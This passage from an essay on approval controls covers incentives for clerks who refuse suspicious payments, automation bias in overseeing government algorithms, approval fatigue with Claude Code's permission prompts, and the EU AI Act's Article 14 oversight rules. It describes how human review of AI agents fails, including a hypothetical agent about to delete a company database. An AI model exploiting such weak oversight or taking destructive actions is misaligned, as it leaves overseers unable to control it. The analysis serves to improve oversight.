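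Rotation has the drawback of moving people away from work they understand. A clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may notice that an email doesn't sound like him, while her replacement has never spoken to him. Rotation also doesn't stop an attack made in a single phone call, because the attacker doesn't need to build a relationship first. Some small organisations, such as Collin's project, have nobody to rotate.

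### Protecting people who refuse

A gatekeeper who spots a suspicious request still has to decide whether to act on it, and her employer affects that decision. Suppose she thinks a request is fraudulent with probability *s*. If she delays a genuine request, she suffers a cost *r*, such as a reprimand. If she approves a fraudulent one, she suffers a cost *b*, such as the blame for the loss. It is in her own interest to delay when

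*s* > *r*/(*r* + *b*)

If the blame for approving a fraud would be 20 times as bad for an employee as the reprimand for a needless delay, she is better off delaying a payment whenever she sees more than about a 1 in 21 chance of fraud. If a needless delay costs her employer $100 and a fraud costs it $120,000, the employer would want her to delay at any chance above about 1 in 1,200. When the chance is between those two figures, she is better off approving a payment that her employer would want her to delay.

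The employer can narrow this gap by promising not to punish an honest refusal and keeping that promise when the request turns out to be genuine. A chief executive whose urgent payment has just missed a deadline has to thank the clerk who held it up. If he shouts at her, everyone in the office learns that refusals are punished despite the promise. The employer should also avoid punishing people who report their own mistakes. James Reason argues that people will report errors only in a just culture, in which everyone understands which actions deserve blame. A clerk who admits to a bad payment within minutes may give the bank time to recall it.

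This protection costs little money, but it can go too far. If approving a request is always risky and refusing one never is, a cautious clerk will refuse everything she doesn't recognise. The employer therefore has to watch how often its staff block genuine requests as well as how often they let bad ones through.

### Choosing staff

Selection can rule out some clearly unsuitable people, such as an applicant with a record of theft. But the personality tests and click records that researchers have studied predict compliance too weakly to identify a safe gatekeeper.

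Selection can even increase the proportion of failures that approvers have in common. An employer that hires only people with the same background and temperament may get approvers who fall for the same pretexts. If people have different vulnerabilities, as Hydari and colleagues concluded from their phishing records, it may be better to pair an approver who quickly spots false invoices with one who is hard to rush. Nobody has shown that employers can do this reliably, but assigning approvers from different departments is an easy way to try.

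### Approving what an AI system does

Some gatekeepers approve a machine's output rather than a colleague's request. They can rely on the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They can then miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents on how people should oversee algorithms that help governments make decisions. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that no good evidence supports any of these approaches, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. In one study he cites, London police thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct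 three times as often as they really were.

The usual remedies have not worked well either. People still show automation bias after training and after being told to check the system's output. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. When people do overrule algorithms, they often make the decision worse. American judges, for example, have frequently ignored advice to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly in doing so than white defendants with the same risk score.

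Green also objects that a human overseer can become a scapegoat. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have been more careful, but the chief and the companies that supplied the system had chosen to give them such a poor tool.

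The evidence is mixed. Green mentions one study in which child welfare workers in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the research he cites also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the overseer may have no way of knowing the right answer. But a programmer who sees that an AI agent is about to delete a company's database should be able to recognize the danger without statistics.

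She may not read the message, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. In Claude Code, an AI agent writes and runs programs, and by default it used to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

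A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

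The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who had seen 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check. But the failure rate is so high that even a large correction would leave a weak barrier. If each reviewer misses 86.4% of dangerous commands, two independent reviewers will both miss a given dangerous command 75% of the time, and five will all miss it 48% of the time.

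A safeguard that constantly interrupts people gives them a reason to remove it. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

### Giving reviewers a job they can do

People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but users still have to read a plan to reject it.

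Another method is to ask the reviewer for her own judgement before she sees the machine's answer. Green considers this promising because studies have found that it improves decisions. It resembles asking a second approver to examine a request without telling her that the first has approved it. However, it takes longer and makes sense only when a person can form a view unaided.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports partly counter this by adding fake weapons to the images that baggage screeners see. An organisation could do the same with harmless test requests. The tests would keep reviewers alert and measure how many bad requests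 they miss, which the organisation can't learn from years without a known loss. Too many tests would waste time and annoy people, and staff might learn to recognise them.

### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias.

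The requirement has not taken effect yet. According to the National Law Review, the rules for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

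Green's evidence suggests that making people aware of automation bias won't do much to prevent it. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier could provide clear instructions and a stop button without anyone knowing whether overseers would notice a mistake in time to press the button.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is dual control, so the beta-factor arithmetic applies. If both people look at the same blurred photograph after hearing that the computer has found a match, the computer's answer is a shared cause that may lead them to the same mistake. The second check would be worth more if the second person had to pick the suspect out of several similar faces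 without knowing which one the computer had chosen.

National or EU lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver could therefore cover the kind of police work that led to the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

### Why keep people at all

Fixed rules can't fully replace people, even though people can perform badly, because rules stop only what their authors thought of. In April 2025, two customers of a British bank who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters came into a branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. Few banks would have a rule for that situation, but a member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers on suspicion of fraud.

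Reason makes a similar point about organisations that run dangerous operations with unusually few accidents. They think constantly about what might go wrong, and they see variability in human behaviour as a way to prevent errors as well as a cause of them. Andres Freund showed this useful kind of variability when he looked into a half-second login delay and exposed the XZ Utils backdoor.

Rules can also block legitimate actions, and a barrier with no discretion would stop a genuine emergency request along with an impostor's false one. A company whose warehouse has flooded may need to pay a new contractor that afternoon, and a patient may need a larger dose than the label allows. Although Green has doubts about overseers, he accepts that officials need discretion because rules can't anticipate every person's circumstances.

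An organisation can get much of the benefit of human judgement by giving its staff more power to stop actions than to allow them. The bank employee who called the police could interrupt a payment that the rules permitted. If the roofers had talked her out of stopping it, the payment would have gone through, as it would have at a bank with no such employee. A clerk who can override a rule is more dangerous, because an attacker who persuades her can get something the rule would have blocked.

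Real emergencies require someone who can grant exceptions. Many hospitals let staff open a patient's record in an emergency without the usual permission, then review every such use. That works for records because most uses are honest and the review deters the rest. Review afterward is not enough for actions that nobody can reverse, such as a wire transfer or a lethal dose. For those, the person who grants the exception should be outside the requester's chain of command and should confirm the emergency through a separate channel before anyone acts.
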